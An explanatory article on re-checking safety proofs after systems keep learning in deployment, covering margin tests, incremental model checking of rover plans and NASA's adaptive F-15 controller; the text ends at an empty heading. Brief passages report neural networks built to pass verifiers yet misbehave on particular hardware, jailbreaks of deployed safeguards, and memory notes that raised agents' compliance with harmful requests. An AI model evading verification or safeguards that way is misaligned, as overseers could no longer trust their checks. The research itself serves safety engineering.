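# Re-verifying safety properties after an agent keeps learning in deployment

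## Why a change in parameters can void a safety proof

Re-verification means checking a safety result again after the system has changed. Engineers have long done this for ordinary software and machinery, after someone deliberately edits the code or replaces a part. A learning system can change without anyone deciding that it should. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, which are numbers set by training, such as the weights of a neural network. If training continues after the system goes into use, those numbers change, and the earlier proof or test describes a version that is no longer in use.

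The problem is older than today's language models. Gordon (2011), in *Asimovian Adaptive Agents*, a paper that first appeared in 2000, described a cycle in which designers verify an agent's plan, deploy the agent, let it learn, and verify the plan again after each change. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a survey of agents that modify themselves, describes a similar problem as "temporal invalidation of safety certification", meaning that a guarantee covers only the version that was checked. For Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Cell Learning*, this matters more than the cost of computing. A released model accumulates benchmark reports, reviews by testers who try to provoke bad behaviour, and external sign-offs, all of which refer to one exact file. The usual ways of teaching the model something new produce a different file, so the operator has to build the evidence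 again.

### Properties and certificates

A safety property states precisely what a system must always or never do under given conditions. Cheng and Yan (2020), in *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, write it in a form that suits any system with inputs and outputs: for every input x in a set D_in of situations under consideration, the output f(x) lies in a set D_out of outputs that engineers accept. For an agent that acts over time, the property covers sequences of actions instead. Gordon's examples include rules that a rover must never deliver samples to its lander while the lander is transmitting to Earth, and that a delivery by one rover must eventually lead to a receipt by the lander. A plan satisfies such a rule only if every sequence of actions it allows satisfies the rule.

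A certificate shows, by a proof or by a bound that holds with a stated probability, that a particular version of a system has a safety property. It covers that version for a given set of inputs and a given model of the environment. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) stresses the model of the environment, which it calls a world model. This is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect the world. For instance, a proof that a robot keeps a metre away from people depends on an assumption about how fast people walk.

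Learning directly changes the version of the system that is running. It can also change the inputs, because the system's actions partly determine what it encounters next. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, point out that users react to a system's answers and that an agent often picks its own next step. The environment can also change for other reasons. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of human drivers who get used to autonomous cars and become more aggressive around them, which would undermine a safety record built up among politer drivers. The safety property changes only when people rewrite it.

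Moving a model to a new machine can take it outside its safety certificate even if its parameters haven't changed. Programs that verify neural networks assume exact real-number arithmetic, but a deployed network rounds its results, and the rounding depends on the order of operations. In a common number format, with rounding downwards, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ comes to 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 comes to 1. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that exploit such differences to behave well under analysis and badly on particular hardware. These networks fooled every verifier the researchers tried. Because the networks were deliberately sabotaged, the result shows what attackers could do more than how often honest deployments go wrong.

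### Proofs, bounds and tests

Evidence of safety comes in three strengths. The strongest is a proof that the property holds for all the stated inputs. The second is a bound that holds with a stated probability, for example 95% confidence that fewer than one input in a hundred breaks the property. The weakest is an evaluation, which gives evidence by testing the system on chosen inputs but proves nothing about untested ones. Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of verifying a system from 0 to 10. Ad hoc testing is level 1. A reliable bound on the probability of failure is level 9, which includes proof as the case where that probability is zero. Level 10 also requires that people can read and check the proof themselves.

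For large language models, most of the evidence is of the weakest kind. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that formal verification, the mathematical proof of such properties, gives a 100% guarantee under specified assumptions, but that the methods of the time could not give strong assurances about how frontier systems behave. Evaluations can miss a great deal even when the model has not changed. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that OpenAI and outside testers examined ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users got around its safeguards within a day.

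A checking procedure is sound if it accepts nothing unsafe, and complete if it accepts everything safe. Accepting an unsafe update is called a false acceptance, and a sound procedure never makes one. Either property is easy to achieve alone. Rejecting every update is sound, and Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) note in *Provably Safe Model Updates* that a mechanism that never changes the model meets their definition of a safe one, provided the model was acceptable to begin with. Accepting every update is complete. Szász and colleagues observe that searching for a counterexample and accepting the system if none is found is also complete, since a safe system has no counterexamples. This method is unsound because the search can miss a counterexample.

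### An example with two parameters

Suppose a unit computes y = wx + b, with parameters w and b and an input x between 0 and 1. The safety property is that y never exceeds 1. When the property is checked, w = 0.7 and b = 0.2. The output rises with x, so it peaks at 0.9 when x = 1, and the property holds with a margin of 0.1.

Now suppose that learning changes w by Δw and b by Δb. At any input, the output changes by Δw·x + Δb. Because x lies between 0 and 1, this change is at most |Δw| + |Δb|, and the new output is at most 0.9 + |Δw| + |Δb|. Any update for which |Δw| + |Δb| is 0.1 or less therefore keeps the property, and nobody needs to look at the unit again. Three updates show what this margin test does:

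| Update | New w | New b | Highest output | Property | Margin test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise w and b by 0.05 each | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.00 | holds | accepts |
| Raise w by 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 1.10 | fails | rejects |
| Raise w by 0.2, lower b by 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.95 | holds | rejects |

The last row shows the drawback of the margin test. The two changes partly cancel, but the test adds up their sizes and ignores their directions, so it counts a total of 0.35, which exceeds the budget of 0.1. The test is sound, meaning it never passes an unsafe change, but it is incomplete because it can reject a safe one.

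Relying on a safety margin is sound only if someone measures each change from the parameters that were verified. If b rises by 0.1 and then by another 0.1, each step looks acceptable compared with the previous version, but together they raise the highest output to 1.1. A system that updates every hour uses up its margin gradually, so someone has to track the total change since verification.

The same arithmetic covers a change in the inputs. With the original parameters, letting x run up to 1.1 raises the highest output by 0.07, to 0.97, which is still safe. Letting x run up to 1.2 raises it to 1.04, which violates the property. Cheng and Yan apply this reasoning to whole networks using a Lipschitz constant, a cap on how fast the output can change as the input changes. In one of their examples, the verified outputs lie between 1 and 8, and anything from −10 to 10 is acceptable. The constant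 is 100 and the new inputs lie within 0.02 of the old ones, so the outputs can move by at most 2 in either direction. They stay between −1 and 10, so the old proof carries over.

### Four responses

One response is to check again after every update. For the unit, this takes almost no computation. Because a straight line is highest at one of its ends, it suffices to compute b and w + b and confirm that neither exceeds 1. This check is both sound and complete. For neural networks, exact verification is NP-complete even for the common types, so in practice the time required can grow very rapidly with the size of the network. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues write that full re-validation is often impractical because it takes too much computing or time, or because the operator can no longer access the training data. Incremental re-verification reuses the earlier proof and checks only what the update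 could have affected. Cheng and Yan found that, for a one-tenth-scale car steered by a neural network, it could take as little as 0.16% of the original time.

Another option is to restrict learning to updates that cannot break the property. The margin test limits the size of updates. If the learner proposes raising w by 0.2, the operator can cut the step to 0.1 and accept it without checking it. A restriction can also limit the kind of update. Lowering w or b by any amount never raises the output for inputs between 0 and 1, so a learner limited to those changes would need no checks. Gordon proved similar results for plans. For example, deleting an action from a plan preserves the properties she studied, while some other learning operators (defined kinds of change) can break them. For neural networks, researchers compute certified parameter regions, which are sets of parameter values that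 they have proved safe as a whole. Every such restriction rules out some safe updates, and the learner might have needed the one in the last row of the table.

A guard lets the learner change freely and checks its output. For the unit, a small fixed component could replace any y above 1 with exactly 1. The combined system then has the property whatever learning does to w and b, though the unit itself may not. If w drifts to 5 while b stays at 0.2, the guard replaces the output for every x above 0.16, so the system returns 1 for most inputs, which is safe but nearly useless. *SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) makes this objection to "shields", guards that block unsafe actions as a system runs. A shield can hide that the learner has forgotten how to behave safely, and building one usually requires a model of the environment. Knowing which of a robot's actions are unsafe is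 much harder than capping a number.

The remaining response is to accept or reject each update by a statistical test. Suppose that w has risen to 0.9, so that the property fails for x above about 0.89. Ten inputs drawn uniformly at random would all miss the fault 31% of the time. If 299 draws pass without a failure, the tester can rule out a failure rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence. But a unit with w = 0.801 breaks the property on only one input in about 800, and it would pass those 299 draws roughly 69% of the time. Accepting that unit is wrong if the property is "y never exceeds 1", but right if the property tolerates failure on 1% of inputs. The figures also assume that inputs in use resemble the test inputs, and the unit would fail far more often if most real inputs were close to 1. Proofs have a similar limit. When a property concerns a whole distribution of inputs and Elmecker-Plakolm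 and colleagues have only a finite sample of it, their guarantee also holds with a stated probability.

### Context, stored memory and parameters

Pacchiardi and colleagues distinguish three levels at which a deployed system can learn. At the first, information builds up in the context, the text available to the model during one session, and disappears when the session ends. At the second, the system writes to a stored memory that it can consult in later sessions. At the third, its parameters change. Standard evaluation assumes a system that does not learn at any of these levels. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Freezing ensures that the deployed model is the same one that was tested.

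A safety test can go out of date even when an agent's parameters stay fixed. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, let agents built on seven language models store notes from harmless tasks, then measured how often the agents carried out harmful requests. On a benchmark of web tasks, the rate rose from 17% to 23% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o. The rate rose in all 21 comparisons, across seven models and three benchmarks, though some of the increases were small. When the researchers replaced the notes with extra instructions of equal length, the rates mostly stayed near their starting points, so the content of the notes was responsible. The notes recorded how to complete tasks but little about when to refuse. A note about lighting something in a kitchen is harmless until the agent retrieves it for the wrong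 request. This is one reason why *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, calls for checks both when a system accepts an update and when it uses what it stored.

An operator can delete a bad note, but the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that there is no reliable way to remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights. It also argues that the same weights hold the model's safety training, and that nothing protects them from later learning. Liu and colleagues offer a partial remedy. Their method keeps each update in a separate file, and subtracting the update restores the released model exactly. They do not claim that the released model's test results still apply while an update is in place.

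Most of the cases that follow concern this third level. Pacchiardi and colleagues concede that testing after every change would be ideal there, but they consider it infeasible for general-purpose systems that adapt often and differently for each user. They propose evaluating whole learning trajectories instead.

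## Planetary rovers that re-check their plans after learning

Re-checking an agent after every change is feasible if a computer can examine everything the agent might do. Gordon posed the problem for such agents with an imaginary mission modelled on Mars Pathfinder. A lander, L, arrives with two rovers. The far rover, F, explores and collects samples, and the intermediary rover, I, carries them to the lander, which sends data to Earth. The agents may have to change their verified plans after landing, for instance because the lander's transmitter breaks, and one of them must then quickly confirm that the new plans are still safe.

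### Plans as finite-state machines

Each agent follows a finite-state plan, which has a fixed set of states, the actions the agent may take in each, and rules for moving between them. F is COLLECTING or DELIVERING, I is RECEIVING or DELIVERING, and L is TRANSMITTING, PAUSING or RECEIVING. At every time step, each agent takes an action that its state allows, observes what the others did, and moves to its next state. In TRANSMITTING, for instance, L may transmit or pause. If I receives samples during that step, L moves to RECEIVING after transmitting, or to PAUSING after pausing. If I delivers instead, L stays in TRANSMITTING. The plan does not determine which allowed action an agent takes, so a check has to cover all of them.

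A rule about several agents depends on how their plans interact, so Gordon joins the plans into a product plan. Each of its states combines one state from each agent, which gives 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 joint states for the rovers and lander. In one of these, F is COLLECTING, I is RECEIVING and L is TRANSMITTING. If F then delivers while I receives and L transmits, both rovers move to DELIVERING and L moves to RECEIVING, so the lander is ready to receive when I is ready to deliver.

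The paper covers three situations. In the first and simplest, there is only one agent. In the second, several agents share the product plan, and the one with the most computing power (here the lander) changes it, checks it and sends out copies. In the third, each agent keeps and changes its own plan, and the lander has to rebuild the product plan after each change before it can check anything.

The check uses model checking, which here means searching all reachable states. The computer starts from each initial joint state, follows every joint action the plans allow, and marks each state it reaches until it finds no new ones. The search must end because the number of states is finite. It either confirms the property or produces a counterexample, a sequence of actions that violates the property.

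The computation required grows exponentially with the number of agents, because each extra agent multiplies the number of joint states by the number of states in its own plan. Three agents with 45 states each have 91,125 joint states, and ten would have about 3.4 × 10¹⁶. Researchers had already found ways to compress such searches, and had checked one system with 10¹²⁰ states. Gordon objected that many of these techniques worked only for certain systems, that few ran without human help, and that none used information about what learning had just changed.

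### Invariance and Response

An Invariance property forbids an action, or a combination of actions, at all times. In temporal logic it is written □¬p, where □ means "always", ¬ means "not" and p is the forbidden action. The rule that I never delivers while L is transmitting, which Gordon calls P1, becomes □¬(I-deliver ∧ L-transmit). To check it, the computer examines every joint action it reaches during the search and reports an error if one is forbidden.

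A Response property requires that one action, the trigger, always eventually leads to another, the response. It has the form □(p → ◇q), where ◇ means "eventually". P2, the rule that a delivery by F must lead to a receipt by L, becomes □(F-deliver → ◇L-receive). This is harder to check because the response might still come later. A violation must go on forever, which in a plan with finitely many states requires a loop. The computer therefore looks for a loop that the agents can enter while a response is still due and repeat without ever producing it.

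The original rover plans satisfy both properties. Gordon remarks that most readers could not tell this from the diagrams, although the plans have only seven states in total.

### Which kinds of learning are safe

The agents in the paper learn by an evolutionary method, which makes small random changes to a plan and keeps those that improve it. In the field each agent has one plan and makes one change at a time, and agents with separate plans take turns. The results do not depend on the evolutionary method, because Gordon states them for learning operators, which are small changes that a learning method could combine into any larger one.

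Most of the operators change a transition, which is a move from one state to another together with the actions that cause it. Specialising a transition reduces the set of actions that cause it, and generalising it expands that set. The table shows which operators are guaranteed to preserve each class of property. The results are the same for a single agent and for a shared plan.

| Learning operator | Single agent or shared plan: Invariance | Single agent or shared plan: Response | Separate plans: both classes |
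|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a transition | preserved | preserved | preserved |
| Specialise a transition | preserved | preserved | preserved |
| Delete an action from a state | preserved | preserved | preserved |
| Redirect an action along another existing transition from the same state | preserved | may fail | may fail |
| Redirect an action so that the agent stays in its state | preserved | may fail | may fail |
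| Redirect an action along a new transition to another state | may fail | may fail | may fail |
| Generalise a transition | may fail | may fail | may fail |
| Add a transition | may fail | may fail | may fail |
| Add an action to a state | may fail | may fail | may fail |

The proof for the first three rows is short. Suppose the old plan satisfied an invariant, and learning then deleted or specialised a transition.

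1. Take any sequence of actions that the new plan allows. It follows some path through the new plan's states.
2. Learning only removed possibilities, so every step on that path was also possible in the old plan. The old plan therefore allowed the same sequence.
3. The old plan satisfied the invariant, so none of its sequences contains the forbidden action, and neither does this one.
4. The same holds for every sequence that the new plan allows, so the new plan satisfies the invariant.

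These steps work for invariants and for any other property that a plan satisfies when all its sequences do, including Response properties. Deleting a transition between a trigger and its response doesn't leave a trigger without a response, because the deletion removes every sequence that used the transition, and all the remaining sequences already contained a response.

The argument holds only if learning never leaves an agent without a next move. Gordon considers only infinite sequences, so if a deletion left a rover stuck after a trigger, the definition would not count the missing response as a violation. The learner also has to confirm that the new plan still allows at least one sequence, since a plan that allows none satisfies every property. The proof also does not protect abilities, such as the lander's ability to transmit, because a requirement to keep an ability is not a rule about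 every sequence. If the lander's transmitter fails and learning deletes the transmit action, the lander can no longer report to Earth, even though P1 and P2 still hold.

Generalising is unsafe because it allows new sequences. Suppose the agents share one plan, and both rovers are DELIVERING while the lander is RECEIVING. In the verified plan, the rovers deliver, the lander receives, and the agents move to a new joint state. Learning then generalises this transition so that the lander may also transmit during the step, perhaps to clear a backlog of data. The agents can now violate P1 in two steps. First, F delivers, I receives and L transmits, which takes them from an initial state to the state with the altered transition. Then I delivers while L transmits.

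An operator is certain to preserve Invariance properties exactly when it cannot make any new state or action reachable. Redirecting an action along an existing transition meets this condition, but it can still break a Response property by creating a loop. In one of Gordon's examples, every action a must eventually lead to an action d. In the agent's second state, action e keeps it there and action a moves it on to where d follows. If learning redirects action a to the second state too, the agent can repeat action a forever and never reach d.

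With separate plans, redirecting can break Invariance as well. Suppose the lander changes its own plan so that it stays in TRANSMITTING after a step in which it transmits and I receives. This makes nothing new reachable in the lander's own plan, but in the product plan I can now be DELIVERING while the lander is still TRANSMITTING. The verified plan avoided this combination by moving the lander to RECEIVING. I's only action in DELIVERING is to deliver, and the lander may transmit again, so P1 fails. Only the deleting and specialising operators stay safe when agents learn separately, and the lander does not need to rebuild the product plan for those.

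### Re-checking only what changed

For the remaining operators, Gordon wrote incremental algorithms that reuse the earlier check. They assume that the property held before the change and that the change affected one entry in one agent's plan. Each entry gives the state that follows a particular joint action in an original state. In the product plan, the change can affect only the entries for that action in joint states that include the original state. The experiments used three agents with 45 states each and 12 joint actions, so the product plan had about 1.09 million entries. A single change affects at most 2,025 of them, and the algorithm updates only those.

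The new search starts from the affected joint states that the earlier search reached, and at first it follows only the altered action. What the agents could do before that point hasn't changed, so the earlier result still covers it. For an Invariance property, the search can also stop following a path when it reaches a joint state that the earlier search visited, because the earlier search already tested everything that follows. For a Response property, it has to continue, because agents that reach the state by a new route may have set off a trigger that still needs a response. In the worst case, the search for either type of property visits every joint state again and saves no work.

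When learning generalises a transition in a single or shared plan, the re-check needs no new search. For an Invariance property, the computer checks whether the earlier search reached the altered state. If it did not, the change is harmless. If it did, the computer checks whether any newly allowed action is forbidden. These two checks give an exact answer and reject the change that let the lander transmit while agent I was delivering.

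The quick test for Response properties is more cautious. It rejects any change that introduces a new trigger. If all the actions that used to cause the transition were responses, the new actions must all be responses too, because an earlier trigger might have depended on the old ones. The test is sound but incomplete, since it rejects some changes after which the response would still have come later.

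### The half-billion-fold speedup

Gordon timed the algorithms on randomly generated plans, averaging 30 runs for each combination of change and property. With 45 states per agent, the checks took the following times:

| Change and property | Full check | Incremental check | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any single change, Invariance | 0.21 s | 0.0005 s | about 400 |
| Any single change, Response | 0.18 s | 0.09 s | about 2 |
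| Generalisation, Invariance (quick test) | 0.21 s | 0.000002 s | about 100,000 |
| Generalisation, Response (quick test) | 2,871 s | 0.000006 s | about 480 million |

The first two rows leave out the time needed to rebuild the product plan. The incremental method cut that time by a factor of more than 300.

The paper's best-known figure, a speedup of about half a billion, comes from the last row. It applies to one operator and one class of property in a shared plan, and it compares a full check with a test of a single transition. Much of the speedup is due to how slow the full check was in that experiment. A full check of a Response property took 0.18 seconds in the second row, where the changes broke nothing, but 48 minutes in the last row, because it found more than 12,500 errors per run on average and each one set off a further search. The single-transition test stops after one verdict,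 so a full check that stopped at its first error would presumably have been much faster. The more general incremental search, which also looked for every error, took about 40 minutes, and its advantage over the full check was not statistically significant.

The quick test's only mistakes were false errors, in which it rejected a change that was safe. Gordon reports that these made up 33% of its predictions for plans with 25 states per agent and 50% for plans with 45. She argues that this is acceptable because an agent could try a long series of changes in less time than one full check takes. The agent could also run the slower search only when the quick test rejects a change, which would remove the false errors.

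### Limits of the method

Gordon acknowledges several limits of the method. It does not cover stochastic plans, in which the next state depends partly on chance, so it cannot show that a failure is unlikely. It also does not handle deadlines, so P2 holds even if the lander receives the samples a million steps after F delivers them. The incremental algorithms handle one change at a time, and the paper leaves open whether a batch of changes needs several incremental checks or one full check. These algorithms also work only for rules about what must happen later or rules in which order doesn't matter. A rule that requires a receipt before every delivery would need a different algorithm.

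The paper offers no way to repair a plan that fails its check. The agent can return to the previous plan and try another operator, which preserves the property but discards the adaptation. If the agent was adapting because the old plan had stopped working, it may be left with a safe plan that is no longer useful.

The proof is also limited because it covers which actions the agents take, but assumes that those actions still do what their names suggest. *Adaptive Cognitive Agents*, by Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues, deals with robots for which this assumption fails. Their agent has a description of what must be true before each action and what should be true afterwards, and it logs what actually happens. Suppose a robot patrols waypoints, and an obstacle keeps diverting it to waypoint 3 when it tries to go from 0 to 1. After a set number of failures, the agent changes the move's expected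 result in the description to waypoint 3. A planner then patches the patrol by adding a move from 3 to 1.

In tests with five waypoints, the planner found a patch in three of ten runs when each extra route had a 10% chance of being open, and in nine of ten when the chance was 50%. Such a patch adds new action sequences, so Gordon's guarantee for deletions does not apply, and a rule that the robot must stay away from waypoint 3 would now fail. Stringer and colleagues wrote their agent in a language that has its own model checker, but they left re-verification to future work because the checker is very slow. They suggest running it while the robot is idle. They also consider verifying the plan in advance against every possible patch up to a certain length, though they expect this to produce an unwieldy number of states.

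### Later work on agents that change their plans

Before a repair takes effect in self-repairing software, the framework built in *Embedding Verification Awareness in Self-Repairing Systems* (Gamble, 2019) estimates which critical properties the repair affects, whether they can be verified again, and how risky a violation would be. Repairs that an automatic tool proposed for one of the project's test programs show why this step is needed. In the program, a traveller collects targets and checks for enemies. One proposed repair removed the enemy check, and another simply marked the target as collected.

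Agents built on language models have the same problem, because they often revise their plans partway through a task. Researchers have translated such plans into state graphs and model-checked them, but the search becomes intractable as plans grow longer. According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), none of the studies it covers did this for realistic long tasks, such as software repairs that may take hundreds of actions. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) makes much the same recommendation as Gordon's paper. Rechecking the whole plan after each change may be best when the plan is small, and incremental checks become useful if the stored proof records which rules a change could affect. *Work Agents* (2026) describes a simpler version, in which the agent records which steps depend on which, uses that record to find the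 results a change affects, and verifies them again.

A language model may also depart from its plan, which Gordon's agents never do. A proof about the plan is then weak evidence of what the agent will do. *Soteria* (2026) therefore verifies the plan first, then checks every tool call before it runs and blocks any that would break a rule. The second check also covers rules that the system failed to verify in the plan.

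Real Mars rovers rely mainly on testing. Since October 2023 the Perseverance rover has used an on-board planner that reschedules activities when one finishes early or runs late. The planner produces new schedules but does not learn, so engineers could test the program instead of each schedule. *In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines, 2024) describes 32 groups of tests that covered 154 requirements. When a new release of the flight software arrived, the team reran a large share of the tests and looked for differences. In December 2025 the rover also drove a route of about 400 metres that the language model Claude had plotted, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*. Engineers checked that plan itself, and NASA reports that they ran the drive commands through a virtual replica of the rover.

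### What carries over to neural networks

Gordon's incremental algorithms are fast because each learning step changes a known entry in the plan. A neural network has no such entries. If one replaced the lander's plan, it would take the current state and the observed actions as inputs and output the next state. Each weight would influence the output for many inputs, so a small change to one weight could redirect transitions anywhere in the plan. In Gordon's terms, such a change would be a batch of unknown operators, which her method does not cover.

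The lander could still get around this because it has only 3 states and 12 joint actions to consider. It could run the updated network on every combination, compare the results with the old table, and re-check from the entries that differ. A network that takes camera images or continuous sensor readings has far too many possible inputs for that. Re-verifying such a network requires other ways of reusing a proof, such as bounding how much the new weights can change its outputs.

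The proof about deletions carries over more easily, because it depends only on which action sequences are possible, not on what produces them. Gordon's plans leave open which of the allowed actions an agent takes, and a neural network could make that choice. The original check covered every allowed choice, so the network could keep learning without invalidating the proof, as long as the plan stayed fixed and the network could choose only allowed actions. This works only for properties that engineers can state in terms of the plan's actions. It would not help with a network that adjusts an aircraft's controls by continuous amounts, where safety depends on the size of each adjustment.

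## A NASA F-15 whose neural network learned in flight

In the 2000s, NASA tested an experimental controller called the Intelligent Flight Control System on a piloted, heavily modified F-15 fighter. The controller's neural network could adjust its weights 80 times a second in flight. Nobody could re-verify the controller at that rate, so NASA relied on a proof about the learning rule and on fixed limits around the network.

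The aim was to keep an aircraft flyable after sudden damage or a fault. A conventional controller can handle moderate changes in how the aircraft behaves, but it can fail when the changes are larger. Bosworth, in *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*, gives the example of an aircraft lost in 1984 after its wings changed sweep without a matching transfer of fuel, which left it too unstable for its control system.

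### How the controller worked

Larson, Burken and colleagues (2009), in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, describe a controller that turns the pilot's stick and pedal movements into commands for the aircraft's control surfaces:

1. **Reference model.** A mathematical description of a well-behaved aircraft converts the pilot's input into a desired rate of rotation and a desired angular acceleration.
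2. **Dynamic inversion.** An ordinary aircraft model predicts the acceleration that a given surface movement will cause. The controller uses a simplified model in reverse, to find the surface movements that should produce the desired acceleration.
3. **Error correction.** The simplified model is never exact, so the actual motion differs from the reference by an error, x_e. The controller adds a correction, U_dd = K_i∫x_e + K_p·x_e + K_d·(dx_e/dt), which responds to the accumulated error, the present error and its rate of change. The three K values, called gains, set the strength of each response.
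4. **The network's added command.** The network adds a further command, U_ad = WᵀBa. This is a weighted sum of its inputs, Ba, which include sensor readings, control commands and a constant. W holds the weights.

Roll, pitch and yaw each had their own small network, and the one for pitch had only seven weights. Bosworth points out that changing some of these weights is mathematically equivalent to changing the controller's gains, so in effect the network retuned the controller during flight.

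### The weight-update law

The weights change according to this law:

dW/dt = −G(Z·Ba + L·|Z|·W)

Z is the learning signal, which the controller computes from the same three forms of the error as in step 3. The product Z·Ba changes each weight in proportion to the error and to the input that the weight multiplies. G, the adaptation gain, sets the speed of learning. The last term, L·|Z|·W, pulls each weight towards zero, more strongly the larger the weight is. When Z is zero, both terms are zero and the weights stop changing.

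A single weight shows how the last term limits growth. Suppose the input never exceeds B in size. The first term pushes the weight at a speed of at most G·|Z|·B, while the last term pulls it back at a speed of G·L·|Z|·|W|. Once |W| exceeds B/L, the last term is larger and the weight shrinks. If B is 1, the weight cannot grow past 2 when L is 0.5, but it can reach 100 when L is 0.01. A larger L gives a tighter bound, but it also pulls the weight away from the value that would cancel the error.

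This argument assumes that the inputs stay within B. Some inputs are sensor readings, which depend on how the aircraft is flying, so a complete proof has to bound the weights and the aircraft's motion together.

### What the stability proof guarantees

Larson and colleagues rely on a Lyapunov stability proof, which guarantees that the tracking error and the weights stay bounded. Such a proof uses a number, V, that is never negative and grows with the errors, much as the energy of a ball in a bowl grows with its height. It shows that V falls whenever it is above some level, so the errors cannot grow without limit. The proof covers every set of weights that the law can produce, so nobody has to repeat it after an update.

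A bounded error can still be dangerous, because the bound may be larger than the aircraft or its pilot can tolerate. Jacklin (2008), in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, adds that Lyapunov proofs do not show how quickly learning converges. A controller could satisfy the proof and still adapt too late to help. The proofs also depend on a mathematical model of the aircraft, and Jacklin warns that they may show nothing about stability once damage changes the values in that model. This is a serious weakness in a controller intended for damaged aircraft. A bound also does not describe how the aircraft handles while the weights are changing.

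### Limits on the network and the aircraft

NASA therefore added protections that did not depend on the proof. It capped the size of each weight. It also set dead zones, which are ranges of small error that the learning law ignores, so that the network would not keep adapting to minor disturbances.

Another layer monitored the flight itself. If any measurement left a preset range, the system switched the network off and returned to the conventional control laws. The monitors ran on the aircraft's main flight computers, which had built-in redundancy and did not learn. The pilot could select either of two sets of limits, which included the following:

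| Quantity | Narrower set | Wider set |
|---|---|---|
| Bank angle | −90° to 90° | −180° to 180° |
| Roll rate | −75 to 75 degrees per second | −300 to 300 degrees per second |
| Vertical acceleration | −1 to 2.1 g | −2 to 5 g |
| Sideways acceleration | −0.5 to 0.5 g | −1 to 1 g |
| Angle of attack | −4° to 12° | −4° to 12° |
| Altitude | 15,000 to 35,000 feet | 15,000 to 35,000 feet |

These limits proved insufficient. The network ran on a single research computer with no backup, and the engineers worried most about a hardover, a fault that drives a control surface rapidly to one side and holds it there. When they simulated one in pitch, the monitor disconnected the network at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. In a simulated roll hardover, the sideways acceleration never reached its limit, so the monitor never disconnected the network.

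The team then built a floating limiter, which checks the network's command instead of the aircraft's response. It places a slowly drifting window around the command. Inside the window, the command can change as fast as the control surfaces can move. A command that keeps moving in one direction reaches the edge and can then move no faster than the window. At that point, the limiter stops the learning and starts a timer. If the command stays at the edge for a tenth of a second in pitch, or a quarter of a second in roll or yaw, the system returns to the conventional control laws. In the same simulated pitch hardover, the limiter held the acceleration to about 2.3 g.

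To check the limiter, engineers simulated demanding manoeuvres repeatedly, inserting a hardover half a second later in each run, so a 20-second manoeuvre took 40 runs. They required structural loads to stay within 80% of the design limit. In one case, the loads passed 200% of the limit without the floating limiter and stayed well below 80% with it. In a few cases with large simulated failures, the limiter was too strict and disconnected the network almost as soon as it engaged.

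This guard protects the aircraft's structure whatever values the network's weights take. It also assumes that the conventional control laws can still fly the aircraft. That was reasonable for an intact test aircraft, but a badly damaged one might need the network because the conventional laws no longer work.

The engineers tested the learning software much like any other software, with scripted simulator tests and a pass or fail result for each requirement. They repeated selected tests after changing a configuration file to correct a problem, but they ran no new tests when the network changed its own weights.

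### Flights with a jammed stabilator

The F-15's two stabilators, the movable surfaces at the tail, provide most of its pitch and roll control. To simulate a failure, the flight computer froze the left one either at its normal position for level flight or 2 or 4 degrees away from it. A pitch command then produced half the expected pitching force and rolled the aircraft.

Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, report how two test pilots rated the aircraft while flying in formation. The pilots used the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 (best) to 10. Without a failure, both gave a 2 for precise tracking. Their ratings with the failure were as follows:

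| Stabilator position | Pilot A, no learning | Pilot A, learning | Pilot B, no learning | Pilot B, learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen at normal position | 5, later 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 2 degrees away | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 4 degrees away | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll |

The ratings show no consistent benefit from the network's learning. Pilot A's rating improved from 5 to 3 on a second attempt without the network's help, apparently because the pilot had learned to fly the faulty aircraft. This left less for the network to improve and makes small differences in the table hard to interpret.

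Adaptation did help in some respects. In Pilot A's flight with the stabilator 2 degrees away, the aircraft responded to pitch commands more quickly, and the unwanted roll from those commands fell by about 30% near the aircraft's natural frequency. The pilot said it felt more like the undamaged aircraft.

For Pilot B, learning made roll control worse. The two ratings of 7 reflect pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections are out of sync with the aircraft's response and keep the aircraft swinging. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the problem in one of these flights mainly to one weight in the pitch network. That weight reduced the unwanted pitching when the pilot rolled, but it also distorted the roll response. In their model, changing a weight in the roll network from −0.15 to −0.50 restored a normal response.

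The network never made that change because the roll errors stayed within the dead zone even during the oscillation, so the learning law treated them as zero. Engineers had set the dead zones at 120% of the errors they saw in moderately aggressive simulated manoeuvres without a failure. A smaller dead zone would have let the network respond, but would also have made it more sensitive to harmless errors.

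The oscillation occurred while the weights were within their limits and the roll errors were small. The property in the stability proof could have held throughout, even though the aircraft was harder to fly.

### Flights with destabilising canards

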